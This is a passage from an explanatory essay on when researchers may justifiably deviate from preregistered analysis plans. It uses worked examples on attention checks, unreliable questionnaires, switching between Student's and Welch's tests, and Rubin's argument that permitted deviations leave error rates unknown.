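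If she analyses everyone, she keeps the comparison that randomisation created. She then estimates the effect of giving people the article, whether or not they read it closely, which researchers call the intent-to-treat effect. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (2023) treats inattention as measurement error in the treatment, which usually pulls the estimate towards zero, but also warns that removing people based on a check after treatment can unbalance the arms. If 10% of people ignored the articles and the flood article raised what the others would pay by $2, the full-sample estimate would be $1.80. That is $0.20 too low, a small error compared with a false effect of $1.23.

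Aronow and colleagues recommend analysing everyone, and the flood researcher has good reason to follow them. Doing so can even strengthen a result. In their survey, including the people who failed the check strengthened the original study's conclusion, because many of them had mistaken a moderate disadvantage of conventional weapons for a large one. If the flood researcher had asked her check questions about a separate passage before anyone saw an article, she could have excluded people who failed without biasing the comparison, although this would have changed the population she studied.

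Published exclusion rules have gone wrong on a similar scale. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* reports a study that lost 68% of its sample to manipulation checks. Its authors suspect that the questions were worded in too complex a way, and they regret not piloting the final materials. They add that the manipulation may have worked on some people who failed the check, and that these people would be difficult or impossible to identify. In *Balancing speed and experience*, preregistered criteria removed 53% of the 694 people in the first study. One criterion kept only people who answered "yes" when asked whether they had responded honestly, so it excluded those who answered "mostly yes". A researcher who applied these rules exactly would still get a perfect adherence score.

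Small details of an instruction check can change who fails it. In one study in *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers*, 9 of 158 participants failed the check. The researchers then added one introductory screen to make it harder, and 127 of 406 failed in the next study.

*Moral echoes*, a published study, also excluded data unequally by condition. Participants responded to music after reading descriptions of its maker, and the researchers discarded a response if the participant failed the check for that description. Of the 68 discarded responses, 45 followed an immoral description, 17 a neutral one and 6 a moral one. The researchers argue that their statistical model can handle uneven groups and that they lost only 5.7% of the data. The damage is limited because the loss is small and the same people usually contributed responses under other descriptions. But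 a model that can handle uneven groups does not necessarily correct for the loss of particular kinds of people.

A grader of the flood study would need to know the wording of each question, the number of failures for each question in each arm, and when people answered. The grader would also need to know what the study was meant to estimate, because the effect of handing someone an article and the effect of reading it call for different analyses. Loosening an exclusion rule is also a way to search for a better result. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* lists decisions about attention and manipulation checks among the choices that researchers can exploit unless they fix them beforehand. Researchers who keep a check must still set a pass mark. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* raised its pass mark from three correct answers out of six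 to five after a pilot suggested that people were not engaged. Requiring all six would have excluded about half the participants.

### Illustrative example: an unreliable measure

A third researcher gives 75 students a ten-item questionnaire about their interest in a subject and correlates their answers with their scores on a later quiz. She expected both measures to have a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people rather than random error. The quiz's reliability is 0.80, but the questionnaire's is only 0.45.

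Random error makes the scores more spread out without making them vary together any more closely, so it shrinks the correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave the formula in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between interest and memory is 0.40, the researcher should expect to observe 0.40 × √(0.45 × 0.80) = 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. With the reliabilities she planned for, she would have expected 0.32. With 75 students, she would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.32, but she has only about a 55% chance of detecting one of 0.24. Following the plan therefore makes her more likely to miss a real relationship but, unlike Student's test with the 20 tutored students, no more likely to find one that isn't there.

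She could keep the questionnaire and correct the estimate by dividing it by 0.60, which turns 0.24 back into 0.40. She wouldn't have to choose among items, but the correction cannot restore the lost information. If she observes 0.24 and treats the reliabilities as known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation still runs from about 0.02 to 0.74.

Researchers more often try to repair the questionnaire by dropping items that do not fit with the others. They usually rely on Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability that rises when the items correlate more strongly. If the researcher may drop up to two of the ten items, she can choose from 56 versions of the questionnaire (1 with every item, 10 with one item dropped and 45 with two dropped). If she may drop any number as long as two remain, she can choose from 1,013. Each version gives a somewhat different correlation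 with the quiz. The 56 versions share most of their items, so picking the best of them is less dangerous than picking the best of 56 unrelated tests, but it can easily move a p-value across 0.05.

Dropping items often helps only a little. If all ten items are equally weak, removing any two lowers the reliability from 0.45 to about 0.40, because a shorter questionnaire averages out less error. If two items have nothing to do with interest and the other eight are equally good, removing those two raises alpha from 0.45 to about 0.53, but the expected correlation rises only from 0.24 to about 0.26.

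A grader also can't assume that reliability rose as much as alpha did. In *Alpha Inflation?*, Kopalle and Lehmann simulated what happens when researchers keep only the items that correlate highly. Some items correlate well in a given sample by chance, so selecting them raises alpha more than it raises true reliability. The inflation was greater in small samples and when researchers kept a smaller fraction of the items. With 75 students, part of any rise in alpha is probably due to chance.

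Researchers do seem to adjust their measures to reach a threshold. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* examines three large collections of published alphas, one of which has more than 89,000 values from industrial and organisational psychology. A common rule of thumb treats .70 as adequate reliability, and the collections contain more alphas at that value than justifiable measurement practices can explain. Selective publication may account for part of the excess, so its size does not show how often researchers picked items to reach .70.

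Some plans do anticipate the problem. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* followed a preregistered rule to look for problematic items and remove them whenever a scale's alpha fell below 0.60. Three scales fell below that threshold, including a self-esteem scale in India with an alpha of 0.34. If alpha is taken as the reliability, a value of 0.34 would shrink a correlation by about 42% even if the other measure were perfectly reliable. Removing items didn't improve any of the three scales, so the researchers used the full scales, as planned, and marked the results as less reliable. If several removals had worked, they would have needed another rule to choose among them.

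*A survey of researchers' attitudes to preregistration in animal research* removed two items from a scale of attitudes and one from a scale of social norms, because the items performed poorly and matched the concept weakly. It also split two other scales into subscales. Internal consistency improved, though one of the new subscales still reached only .65. These may all have been good decisions, but they show how many choices a researcher has when rebuilding a measure.

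A grader of the interest study would therefore need the wording of all ten items, the answers to each, and some knowledge of what interest in a subject consists of. From the answers alone, the grader could tell that an item correlates poorly with the others, but not whether it is a bad question or the only one that measures some part of the concept.

### One standard remedy or many

A good reason to leave the plan does not always determine which analysis should replace it, but in the tutoring study it nearly does. If the scores are roughly normal, the unequal variances and unequal group sizes justify both abandoning Student's test and choosing Welch's. A grader who has confirmed them has little left to decide, and the researcher had little room to pick a test for the result it gave.

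In the interest study, by contrast, a grader can agree that a reliability of 0.45 is too low and still have no grounds for preferring one of the 55 shortened questionnaires to another. The researcher may have tried several and kept the one that correlated best with the quiz, and her justification would read the same if she had. The grader therefore needs to know both why she changed the measure and how she chose the new one.

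The flood study falls between the other two examples, with a few main options. Analysing everyone has the best statistical support if the aim is to estimate the effect of receiving the article. A researcher interested only in attentive readers can reasonably argue for dropping the faulty question, but then has to justify the pass mark for the remaining questions.

The number of possible remedies depends on the reason for the deviation as much as on the type of problem. If item 7 was mistranslated, it is clear which item to remove, and a grader can check the translation, whereas a low alpha doesn't single out any item. *The quizzical failure of a nudge on academic integrity education* reports an additional analysis that removed one question from the measure of understanding because its wording was possibly misleading. The paper kept the planned measure for the main analysis and disclosed the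 additional one as a deviation. The objection applied only to that question, so the researchers had no choice about which one to remove.

The ceiling effect in the original quiz study resembles the unreliable questionnaire more than the unequal variances, because it gives the researcher a reason to distrust the t-test without singling out a replacement. A grader who confirms the ceiling effect therefore knows only that the researcher had a reason to look for another test. Even a researcher who decides to use ranks has more than one test to choose from. *Psychologists Should Use Brunner-Munzel's Instead of Mann-Whitney's U Test* shows that Mann-Whitney's, the usual rank-based test, can lead to wrong conclusions even in large samples when a strong assumption of its own fails, and recommends Brunner-Munzel's instead. *Robust tests should be the default, not the backup* advises researchers to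 plan a test that tolerates such problems from the start, so that they don't have to choose one after seeing the data.

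## What makes a deviation justified

A researcher who finds a real defect in her data still has to show that deviating from the plan led to a better-supported conclusion than following it would have. The psychologist Daniël Lakens compares the two options by their severity (how hard it was for a false claim to pass the test) and their validity (how close the conclusion is to the truth).

### Severity and validity

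Lakens builds on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severity, in which a claim has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed that test had it been false. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo (2026) measures the severity of a significance test as the probability that the data would have shown a smaller difference if there were no effect. In a properly designed test, this is one minus the p-value. In the quiz study, the planned t-test (p = 0.07) gives a severity of 0.93 and the rank-based test (p = 0.03) gives 0.97.

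The severity is 0.97 only if the researcher would have used ranks whatever the t-test had shown. If she would have reported whichever test gave the smaller p-value, she had two chances to get a p-value of 0.03 or lower. With no real effect, at least one of the tests would do so in 3% to 6% of studies, depending on how often the two agree, so the severity is between 0.94 and 0.97. If she had been willing to choose among six tests, it could be as low as 0.82. A grader who sees only the rank-based result can't tell which figure applies.

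Looking at the data before deciding what to claim does not always lower severity. Mayo once worked out what had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. She used the dent both to form her hypothesis and to test it, but little else could have left a dent of that shape, so a false hypothesis would probably not have fitted. Picking the smallest of six p-values does lower severity, because one of them may well be small by chance. A grader should therefore ask whether a choice made it easier for a false claim to pass.

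*Preregistration and Transparency*, a chapter of Lakens's textbook, defines validity as "the approximate truth of an inference". Validity is therefore a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, unlike severity, which is a property of the test itself. Suppose the researcher who studied interest and memory discovers that a translator had turned item 7 of her questionnaire into a question about something else. If she keeps the item, her correlation will partly reflect the wrong thing, however strict the test. Removing it makes her conclusion more valid. But if she checked the translation only because the correlation had disappointed her, she also gave a false claim a second chance to pass. Lakens thinks such a trade can be worthwhile, since a less severe but more valid test may lead to a claim closer to the truth.

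*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) argues that a deviation can also increase severity. In the tutoring study, for example, with 20 variable scores and 80 uniform ones, Student's test has a false-positive rate of about 18%, so a result that only just reaches significance has a severity of 0.82 instead of the planned 0.95. Welch's test brings it back to about 0.95. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* (Rubin, 2024) points out that Mayo's account already requires the statistical assumptions to hold approximately. Keeping to a plan whose assumptions have failed may therefore reduce severity.

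The textbook chapter uses "severity" more broadly than Mayo does, to include the probability that a true prediction passes. This is why it counts excluding drunk participants as a gain in severity, because random answers mostly hide real effects and seldom create false ones.

Severity is a probability, at least in principle, but validity has no unit, so a grader cannot calculate how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Some trades are plainly poor, such as choosing among 56 versions of a questionnaire to raise an expected correlation from 0.24 to 0.26. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that a deviation may prevent a flawed procedure or may add data-dependent decisions that invalidate the inference if nobody accounts for them. Lakens expects that in practice a preregistered test with a deviation will still be more severe than one that was not preregistered,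 but Rubin objects that allowing deviations leaves the error rate unknown.

### Five reasons for deviating

Lakens distinguishes five situations in which researchers may need to deviate:

- Something unforeseen happens. In one experiment in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, the researchers excluded a participant after realising that this person had already taken part in the previous experiment. They then wrote the exclusion into the plan for the next one.
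- The plan contains an error, such as "twenty minutes" for two in the quiz study's exclusion rule. Following it literally could remove most of the class.
- The plan lacks information. The quiz researcher did not specify what to do with a student who leaves half the questions blank. Her decision would be an unregistered step rather than a deviation, but she would still have to justify it.
- The data violate an assumption that nobody had tested. Lakens's own example, according to Rubin, is a switch from Student's test to Welch's when the variances turn out to be unequal.
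- The data refute an auxiliary hypothesis, which is a claim that researchers take for granted in order to test their main one. The researcher in the interest study took it for granted that her questionnaire was reliable, and a reliability of 0.45 shows that it was not.

A problem can belong to two of these categories. The ceiling effect in the quiz study violates the t-test's assumption of normality, and it also refutes the auxiliary hypothesis that the quiz could distinguish a good memory from a very good one. The rank-based test addresses only the normality problem, so if the researcher's stated reason for the deviation is that the quiz was too easy, the test doesn't fix the problem she identified.

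None of the five reasons is sufficient by itself. Willroth and Atherton propose a stricter rule than Lakens's trade-off, placing deviations on a spectrum from strictly necessary to completely arbitrary. A deviation is necessary if, for instance, the team forgot to collect a planned variable. Others, such as replacing an analysis that does not match the research question, are not necessary but "unequivocally improve" the research. Willroth and Atherton consider both kinds likely to be justifiable. They suggest keeping the planned analysis as the main one and reporting the alternative as a supplement if the change is merely one that some people would prefer. They advise against arbitrary changes, such as moving from a two-sided to a one-sided test.

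Under this rule, the quiz researcher should probably keep her t-test as the main analysis, because competent statisticians disagree about whether a rank-based test would be better. Under Lakens's approach, she could argue that the gain in validity outweighs the loss of severity. The stricter rule leaves less room for argument, but someone still has to decide what counts as an unequivocal improvement.

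### Reporting a deviation

Readers can apply either approach only if they know about the deviation. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, just four manuscripts (28%) either followed their plan or disclosed every departure from it. Willroth and Atherton designed a table for these disclosures, with one row per deviation. Authors choose the type, reason and timing from drop-down menus and write the rest themselves. The quiz researcher could fill in her row like this:

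| Column | What the author enters | Entry for the quiz study |
|---|---|---|
| Type | One of ten kinds of change, such as sample size, covariates or analytic approach | Analytic approach |
| Reason | One of six, such as a typo, new knowledge or a reviewer's suggestion | Planned analysis inappropriate because of the data |
| Timing | One of five stages, from before data collection to after the planned results are known | After results known |
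| Original wording | The relevant sentence of the plan | "We will compare the two groups' average scores using Student's t-test." |
| Description | What the author did instead, and why | More than half of the students who wrote a summary scored 20 out of 20, so I used a rank-based test. |
| Reader impact | How the change may affect a reader's interpretation | The planned test gave p = 0.07 and the rank-based test gave p = 0.03, so the finding depends on the change. |

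Willroth and Atherton's own example is a row from a study of personality and age. They had planned to subtract 26 from each person's age and divide the result by 10, but because of a miscommunication they did only the subtraction. In the last column, they explain that dividing by 10 changes the units of a coefficient but not its direction or statistical significance, and that they corrected the mistake before they knew the results. A reader can check the point about units with simple algebra. The quiz researcher's entry is just as honest, but it gives readers two answers and no way to choose between them.

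The timing column is probably the most useful part for a grader. An author can easily write a paragraph about ceiling effects without mentioning that she had already seen p = 0.07, but the column's menu makes her choose a stage. The deviations table in *Loss avoidance during social interactions* has no timing column. It gives the reason for excluding the repeat participant but not whether the researchers knew the results when they made that decision.

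Readers still have to trust the author about the timing of a deviation and the reasons for it. In *Multi-Stage Registration*, an invented researcher, Reggie, adds participants and removes data before analysing anything and reports both changes, but a standard preregistration does not document when or why he made them. Willroth and Atherton's table also has no column for other remedies the author considered or tried. The author writes the table's entry on reader impact and may have an interest in making the impact look small.

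Some institutions have begun to encourage this kind of reporting. *PreReg*, an app on the Leibniz Institute for Psychology's website, guides authors through a similar form and produces a document they can link to their preregistration. The journal *Psychological Science* has retired its preregistration badge, which it used to award even when the plan was vague. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, authors must now state which parts of a study they preregistered and whether they deviated. The journal also strongly encourages them to complete Willroth and Atherton's table. Reviewers and editors then weigh how much each deviation or unregistered step increases the risk of bias. The editor-in-chief, Simine Vazire, says that departing from a plan may sometimes be much better than sticking to it.

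### How editors respond to deviations

Willroth and Atherton also invited 170 editors from 16 psychology journals to take a survey about deviations, and analysed the answers of 34. They asked the editors to imagine a manuscript whose authors disclose and explain a deviation, and then one with an undisclosed deviation that is discovered during peer review. The editors rated how each case would affect their view of the manuscript, from 1 (a significant negative impact) to 5 (a significant positive impact), and how much it would affect their decision, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

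| | Disclosed and explained | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| View of the manuscript (1–5) | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Share noting "it depends" | 38% | 6% |
| Effect on the decision (1–3) | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Share noting "it depends" | 59% | 12% |

Editors largely agreed that hiding a deviation is bad, but agreed much less about disclosed deviations, which some rated 1 and others 5. Those who answered "it depends" mentioned the size of the deviation, whether it improved the plan, whether it might be strategic, and whether the authors had adjusted their conclusions. Editors raised these questions of merit mostly when the authors had disclosed the deviation.

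The editors ranked the authors' transparency first among seven factors that might affect their decision. They also rated particular types of deviation and reasons for deviating on a scale from never to always justifiable. Willroth and Atherton conclude from those ratings that there is no straightforward answer to when researchers should deviate.

The survey is small, and the editors were responding to a hypothetical manuscript. They also reported preregistering 60% of their own research on average, so they may know more about deviations than most editors. Still, a grader who copied their priorities would mainly score disclosure.

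### What a grader has to find out

To score merit as well, a grader needs to answer five questions about each deviation. Data and logs are enough to answer only some of them.

| Question | Useful evidence | Can data and logs settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the violation occur? | Group sizes, standard deviations, plots, failure counts | Usually |
| Did it matter? | A simulation of the planned test | Mostly |
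| Does the remedy fit? | Knowledge of the statistics and the subject | No |
| Was the choice outcome-blind? | A dated log of every analysis | Only if it shows that the choice came first |
| Would other remedies change the conclusion? | The results of those remedies | Yes, once someone has listed them |

A violated assumption may matter little, since Williams and Albers note in *Dealing with Distributional Assumptions in Preregistered Research* that the consequences can range from small changes in error rates to badly biased estimates. To see where a study falls in that range, a grader can generate thousands of artificial datasets with the same violation but no true effect, run the planned test on each and count the false positives. For the tutoring study, this would reveal a serious problem with groups of 20 and 80 but almost none with two groups of 50. The simulation doesn't use the observed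 difference between the groups, so the study's result cannot sway the grader. It only mostly settles the question, because it requires some assumptions about the population.

A simulation can also show whether a remedy controls false positives, but not whether the remedy still answers the original question. The t-test compares average scores, while a rank-based test assesses, roughly, whether a student from one group tends to outscore a student from the other. If a college wants to know how many points a written summary adds, the rank-based test does not answer that. *Preregistration and Transparency* mentions the term "Type 3 error" for an analysis that answers a question unrelated to the prediction. Detecting one requires understanding the study's purpose.

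Whether a choice was outcome-blind depends partly on what prompted it. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) gives examples from economics. Researchers might pool two treatment groups only because the planned analysis found nothing, or test a new model only because the data violate an assumption of the planned one. The paper applies methods that correct the inference for such triggers, but using them requires knowing what the trigger was.

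A log is better at showing that a choice was outcome-blind than at showing that it wasn't. If the quiz researcher's log shows that she chose ranks before she ran any test or compared the groups, the p-values cannot have influenced her, unless she had already tried tests in other software that the log doesn't cover. If she ran the t-test first, the log shows that she knew the result, but not that it affected her decision.

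Some diagnostics also reveal the result. The quiz researcher reported that more than half of the students who wrote a summary scored 20. To learn this, she had to look at that group separately, and she could then guess that it had done better. If she had counted the perfect scores among all eighty students with the group labels hidden, she would have found the ceiling effect without learning anything about the difference between the groups.

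The remaining question is whether other reasonable remedies lead to a different conclusion. As Rubin describes it, Lakens proposes that peers consider which other plausible and defensible analyses the researcher could have chosen, and what results they give. Running these alternatives is easy, but deciding which ones to include takes judgement. If the alternatives and the planned analysis all lead to the same conclusion, it hardly matters whether the choice was outcome-blind, because no choice among them would have changed the conclusion. If they disagree, as they do in the quiz study, the researcher's reasons for her choice matter much more.

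### Hard cases

Suppose the tutoring researcher has the less harmful pattern of unequal variances, in which the 20 tutored students vary less than the other 80. She runs Student's test and gets p = 0.09. Disappointed, she looks at the variances for the first time, switches to Welch's test and gets p = 0.01. Her choice was not outcome-blind, but a grader should probably accept it. The unequal variances made Student's test too strict, and Welch's test is the standard remedy. With this pattern, a difference that is significant under Student's test is almost always significant under Welch's too. Trying both tests therefore barely raised her chance of a false positive above the 5% she would have had with Welch's test alone.

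Checking the variances only after a disappointing result would do harm in her other studies. In a study where the smaller group varied more, Student's test might give her a false finding, and she would have no reason to check the variances. A grader reviewing her deviations would never see that study, because she would have followed the plan. Both researchers switched at the same point, but the quiz researcher deserves less trust than the tutoring researcher because she had several remedies to choose from and her finding depends on which one she picked.

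A reviewer's request needs the same scrutiny. Suppose a reviewer asks the tutoring researcher to adjust for the applicants' earlier grades. The correspondence usefully proves that the idea was not hers, but the reviewer had probably read her results before suggesting it. She can also accept requests that help her and argue against those that don't. A lottery assigned the tutoring, so the comparison is unbiased without the adjustment and there is no violation to correct. She should keep the planned analysis and report the adjusted one beside it, as Willroth and Atherton recommend for a reviewer's preferences. The unequal variances, however, would be a good reason to change the main test, whether the reviewer or the researcher noticed them.

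Researchers can use a small violation of a test's assumptions as a pretext for switching tests. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 200 people whose scores are slightly skewed. A formal test of normality detects the skew, as such tests often do in large samples, and she switches from a t-test with p = 0.06 to a rank-based test with p = 0.04. In a simulation, this much skew would barely affect the t-test's error rate. Rank-based tests are often better at finding effects in skewed data, which would have been a good reason to plan one, but this does not show that the planned test had failed. The switch also made a non-significant result significant. A grader should reject the justification even though the violation occurred. If both tests had given p = 0.01, the switch would have been unnecessary but harmless, and a grader would have little reason to penalise it.

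Finally, an analyst may follow the plan even though its assumption has clearly failed. Suppose that, in the tutoring study with the more harmful pattern, the researcher runs Student's test, gets p = 0.01 and reports a finding without mentioning the variances. Welch's test would have given p = 0.10. She has a perfect adherence score and no deviations to report, but her conclusion is less well supported than she says. Claesen and colleagues write that strictly following a methodologically deficient plan would be "bad statistical judgement".

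A grader who examines only deviations will miss this case and give analysts a reason to follow bad plans. Vazire similarly argues that if journal reviewers looked for flexibility only in preregistered studies, researchers would have an incentive not to preregister. The grader should therefore check the planned test's assumptions even when the analyst followed the plan. However, this weakens one of the plan's main attractions for the analyst, who can no longer defend her choice of test merely by saying she registered it. In the tutoring study, she could protect herself by reporting the planned result, the two standard deviations and the result of Welch's test, and by basing her conclusion on Welch's test.

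## Whether allowing deviations leaves the error rate unknown

An error rate describes how often a procedure would err over many studies, but a grader who weighs each deviation on its merits judges one study at a time. Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* that once researchers may deviate for good reasons, nobody can say what their error rate is. If so, having a plan makes it no easier to judge how severely a study tested its hypothesis, however carefully a grader examines the reasons for deviating.

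### Rubin's argument

The argument uses Mayo's sense of severity, and it has five steps:

1. A Type I error rate belongs to a procedure over repeated samples, not to any one result.
2. Advocates of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison". A researcher who takes this advice follows a procedure that includes her readiness to deviate.
3. Different samples would give her different reasons to deviate, so her procedure would run different tests in different samples. She might use Student's t-test when the variances look equal and Welch's when they don't.
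4. Nobody can foresee every problem that a sample might present, so the number of tests is unknown.
5. The error rate rises with the number of tests, so it is unknown too, and so is the severity.

These forking paths involve no dishonesty, and Rubin stresses that such a researcher picks each test on conventional grounds because she wants a valid inference rather than a particular result. The argument applies even when the researcher follows her plan. If the tutoring researcher finds equal variances and runs the test she registered, her error rate is as uncertain as if she had deviated, because she would have switched tests had the variances differed.

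Most researchers seem to treat their plans as adjustable. Rubin collects reviews from five fields and finds that, on average, about three-quarters of preregistered studies deviated from their plans at least once. He accepts that a plan helps others judge a test's severity if the researcher treats the plan as fixed. But he thinks treating it as fixed makes sense only where people understand the background conditions very well, as in factory quality control.

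The first three steps are hard to deny. The weak point is the fifth, the inference that the error rate is unknown because the number of tests is unknown.

### What the familywise formula measures

The usual formula for several tests gives the familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive among them. If there are no real effects, a test with error rate α avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If there are k independent tests, they all avoid one with probability (1 − α)^k, so

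familywise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^k

With α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.8% for two independent tests of true null hypotheses and 14.3% for three. In Rubin's example, a researcher plans three tests and reports only the significant one, and the minimum severity falls from 0.95 to 0.86.

The formula assumes that a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another no more likely. This is not true of two tests of the same difference in the same data. If chance has given the students who wrote summaries higher quiz scores, the t-test and the rank-based test will both tend to pick that up. For two tests with normally distributed statistics, the familywise rate depends on their correlation:

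| Correlation between the two tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 7.0% |
| 0.99 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 5.0% |

In large samples of normal scores, the t-test and the usual rank-based test correlate at about 0.98. A researcher who always reported the smaller of the two p-values would therefore have an error rate of about 6%. With strongly skewed scores, the correlation is lower and the error rate is a little over 7%.

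In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) calls the formula an upper bound, but in his main example he uses it as if it gave the actual rate. A researcher gets p = 0.061 from 328 people, removes one outlier, gets p = 0.032 and reports only the second result. Rubin puts the error rate at 9.8%. Two tests that share all but one of their participants are almost perfectly correlated, so the rate for these two alone is probably closer to 6%. He reasonably adds that someone who does this would probably have tried other changes if the result had still not been significant without the outlier, and nobody knows how many.

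The formula also describes a researcher who runs all k tests on every sample and declares an effect if any is significant. The well-meaning researcher in Rubin's argument runs only one test per sample. Her error rate is the average of each test's error rate in the samples where she uses it, weighted by how often she uses it. If she uses Student's test in 70% of samples and Welch's in 30%, and each gives false positives in 5% of the samples where she uses it, her overall rate is 5%. Adding ten more tests with the same 5% rate in their own samples would not change her overall rate.

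The number of tests alone does not determine the error rate. Forking paths raise the error rate when the samples that lead a researcher to a test are also the ones in which that test tends to give false positives. This depends on whether she switches tests by a written rule, by an unwritten judgement of the diagnostics, or after seeing the result.

### Switching by a written rule

Anyone can simulate a written rule, so its error rate under stated conditions is not unknown. Suppose the tutoring researcher's plan tells her to use Welch's test if one group's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other's, and Student's test otherwise. With 20 tutored students, 80 others and normal scores, the approximate error rates are:

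| True SD of tutored students (others have 1) | Always Student | Switching rule | Always Welch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.25 | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 18% | 6% | 5% |

When the tutored students' standard deviation is twice as large, the difference usually shows in the sample, so the rule removes most of the excess false positives. When the difference is slight, the rule seldom applies, and the researcher usually runs Student's test anyway. She would do better to plan Welch's test from the start.

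Zimmerman (2004), in *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances*, reached the same recommendation by simulating a more formal rule, in which researchers choose between Student's test and Welch's based on the result of Levene's test for equal variances. The rule failed to keep the error rate at its stated level and usually made matters worse. The error rate changed more with small samples and with slight differences in variance. Even Welch's test became less valid when researchers used it only after Levene's test had indicated unequal variances.

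Rules based on normality can have a good error rate overall and a very poor one in some samples. Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, simulated a common rule that runs a t-test if the scores pass the Shapiro-Wilk test for normality and the Mann-Whitney rank-based test if they fail. They drew pairs of groups, with 10 to 50 people in each, from normal, uniform and strongly skewed populations, with no real difference between the groups. The rule's overall error rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.6% across these conditions.

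The false positive rate could be far higher among samples that passed the check. In one condition, the populations were skewed, each group had 30 people, and the check used the residuals (each score minus its group's average). Of the samples that passed at the 5% level, 61% gave a false positive on the t-test. The overall rate was only 4.8%, because samples of this size from a skewed population almost never passed. The few that passed happened to look normal, and the t-test's usual error rate does not hold for samples selected this way.

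Midway and White (2025), in *Testing for normality in regression models*, found much less trouble with checking raw data for normality, which textbooks call a mistake because the assumption concerns residuals. Of the papers they reviewed, 90% in biology and 70% in ecology had checked raw data. In their simulations, which pooled both groups' raw scores for the check, error rates were about 4% to 6% among samples that failed it. Rates were also close to 5% among non-normal samples that passed, except in one condition where hardly any passed.

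The difference from Rochon and colleagues' results probably arises because pooled scores don't show who was in which group. If a treatment does nothing, random assignment could have divided the same scores between the groups in any way, so a check on the pooled scores can't favour samples in which the groups happen to differ. The quiz researcher would get the same protection by counting perfect scores with the group labels hidden. Pooling has a drawback when the effect is real, because two normal groups with different averages can look non-normal when combined.

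Statisticians still disagree about whether to check assumptions in this way. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) argues that the important question is how the combined procedure performs, not whether the assumptions are true. It describes the evidence as mixed and notes that surprisingly many authors advise against the checks. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, explain that a combined procedure can detect more real effects than either test alone when some datasets meet an assumption and others don't.

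### Switching without a written rule

Rubin's argument is mainly about researchers who are ready to switch when the diagnostics look bad but have not written down when they would. Nobody can simulate their decisions exactly. The tutoring researcher, for example, has not said how unequal the variances would have to be for her to switch, and she may meet problems she has not thought of.

Her error rate may still fall within a fairly narrow range. Suppose the tutored students' true standard deviation is twice that of the others, and she would have switched to Welch's test at some ratio between 1.2 and 2. Her exact error rate is then unknown, but it is between about 5% and 12%, which is lower than the 18% she would get by never switching. Rubin describes deviations as inflating the error rate, but in this study they reduce it, because the planned test's error rate was already above 5% for these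 data.

The range is this narrow only because there is one standard remedy. The researcher in the interest study could choose from 55 shortened questionnaires. If her choice depended even slightly on the correlation with the quiz, her error rate could be well above 5%, and nobody could say by how much.

### Switching after seeing the result

If the tutoring researcher looks at the variances only when Student's test is not significant, she has two tests in every study. The familywise formula therefore gives 9.8% whichever group varies more, but the real rate is still about 18% when the 20 tutored students vary more, since she never questions a significant result, and about 5% when they vary less.

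A grader often can't tell this kind of switching from the kind based on diagnostics. Rubin discusses an example from Mayo and the statistician David Cox, in which a researcher plans to relate y to x but ends up relating log y to log x. Mayo and Cox would correct the p-value if the researcher tried both and kept the more significant result, but not if the researcher switched because the logarithms gave a straighter line. Rubin asks what to do when the logarithms give both the straighter line and the smaller p-value. Whether to correct the p-value then depends on the researcher's motive, which the data don't reveal.

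Rubin's conclusion holds for a researcher who keeps trying remedies until one works. Even a complete list of the tests she ran would not be enough to determine her error rate, which also depends on how many she would have run on other samples.

### Three replies

Lakens replies that peers can check what results the other plausible analyses give. Rubin objects that this examines only the sample at hand, while other samples would require other analyses. The objection is strong if a researcher may base her claim on any one of the analyses, but much weaker if she needs all of them to be significant.

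Rubin's 2026 paper explains why. A researcher who rejects a null hypothesis only when all of several tests are significant needs no correction for the number of tests, since adding a test can never make a false rejection more likely. If one valid test is always included, the error rate cannot exceed that test's 5%, whatever other tests the researcher adds in other samples. The quiz researcher would fail this standard, because her t-test gave a p-value of 0.07. Requiring every test to be significant would also make her miss more real effects, particularly if she included a poor test. The tutoring researcher would have to include Welch's test, since Student's test alone would not keep the error rate at 5%.

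In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo replies that a search that uses the data twice isn't always harmful. Searching a whole database for a match to a criminal's DNA is still a severe test, like her search for the car that dented her Camaro, because a false match is so improbable. Rubin's formula also gives a low error rate for the DNA search. If the chance of a false match is one in a billion for each person and the database holds a million people, the chance of any false match is about one in a thousand, even though k is a million. Mayo also points to the 1919 eclipse photographs used to test Einstein's theory, where scientists used the same data to find out why one set was blurred and to test that explanation.

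These examples don't show that it is safe to choose a 5% test after seeing its result. Checking assumptions is a better comparison, but Mayo's defence of it depends on the check being independent of the main question. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), the statistician Christian Hennig objects that most checks are not exactly independent, because a model that held before the check usually no longer holds exactly among the samples that pass it. He concludes that researchers have to investigate the effect of a check case by case, as Rochon and colleagues did for normality.

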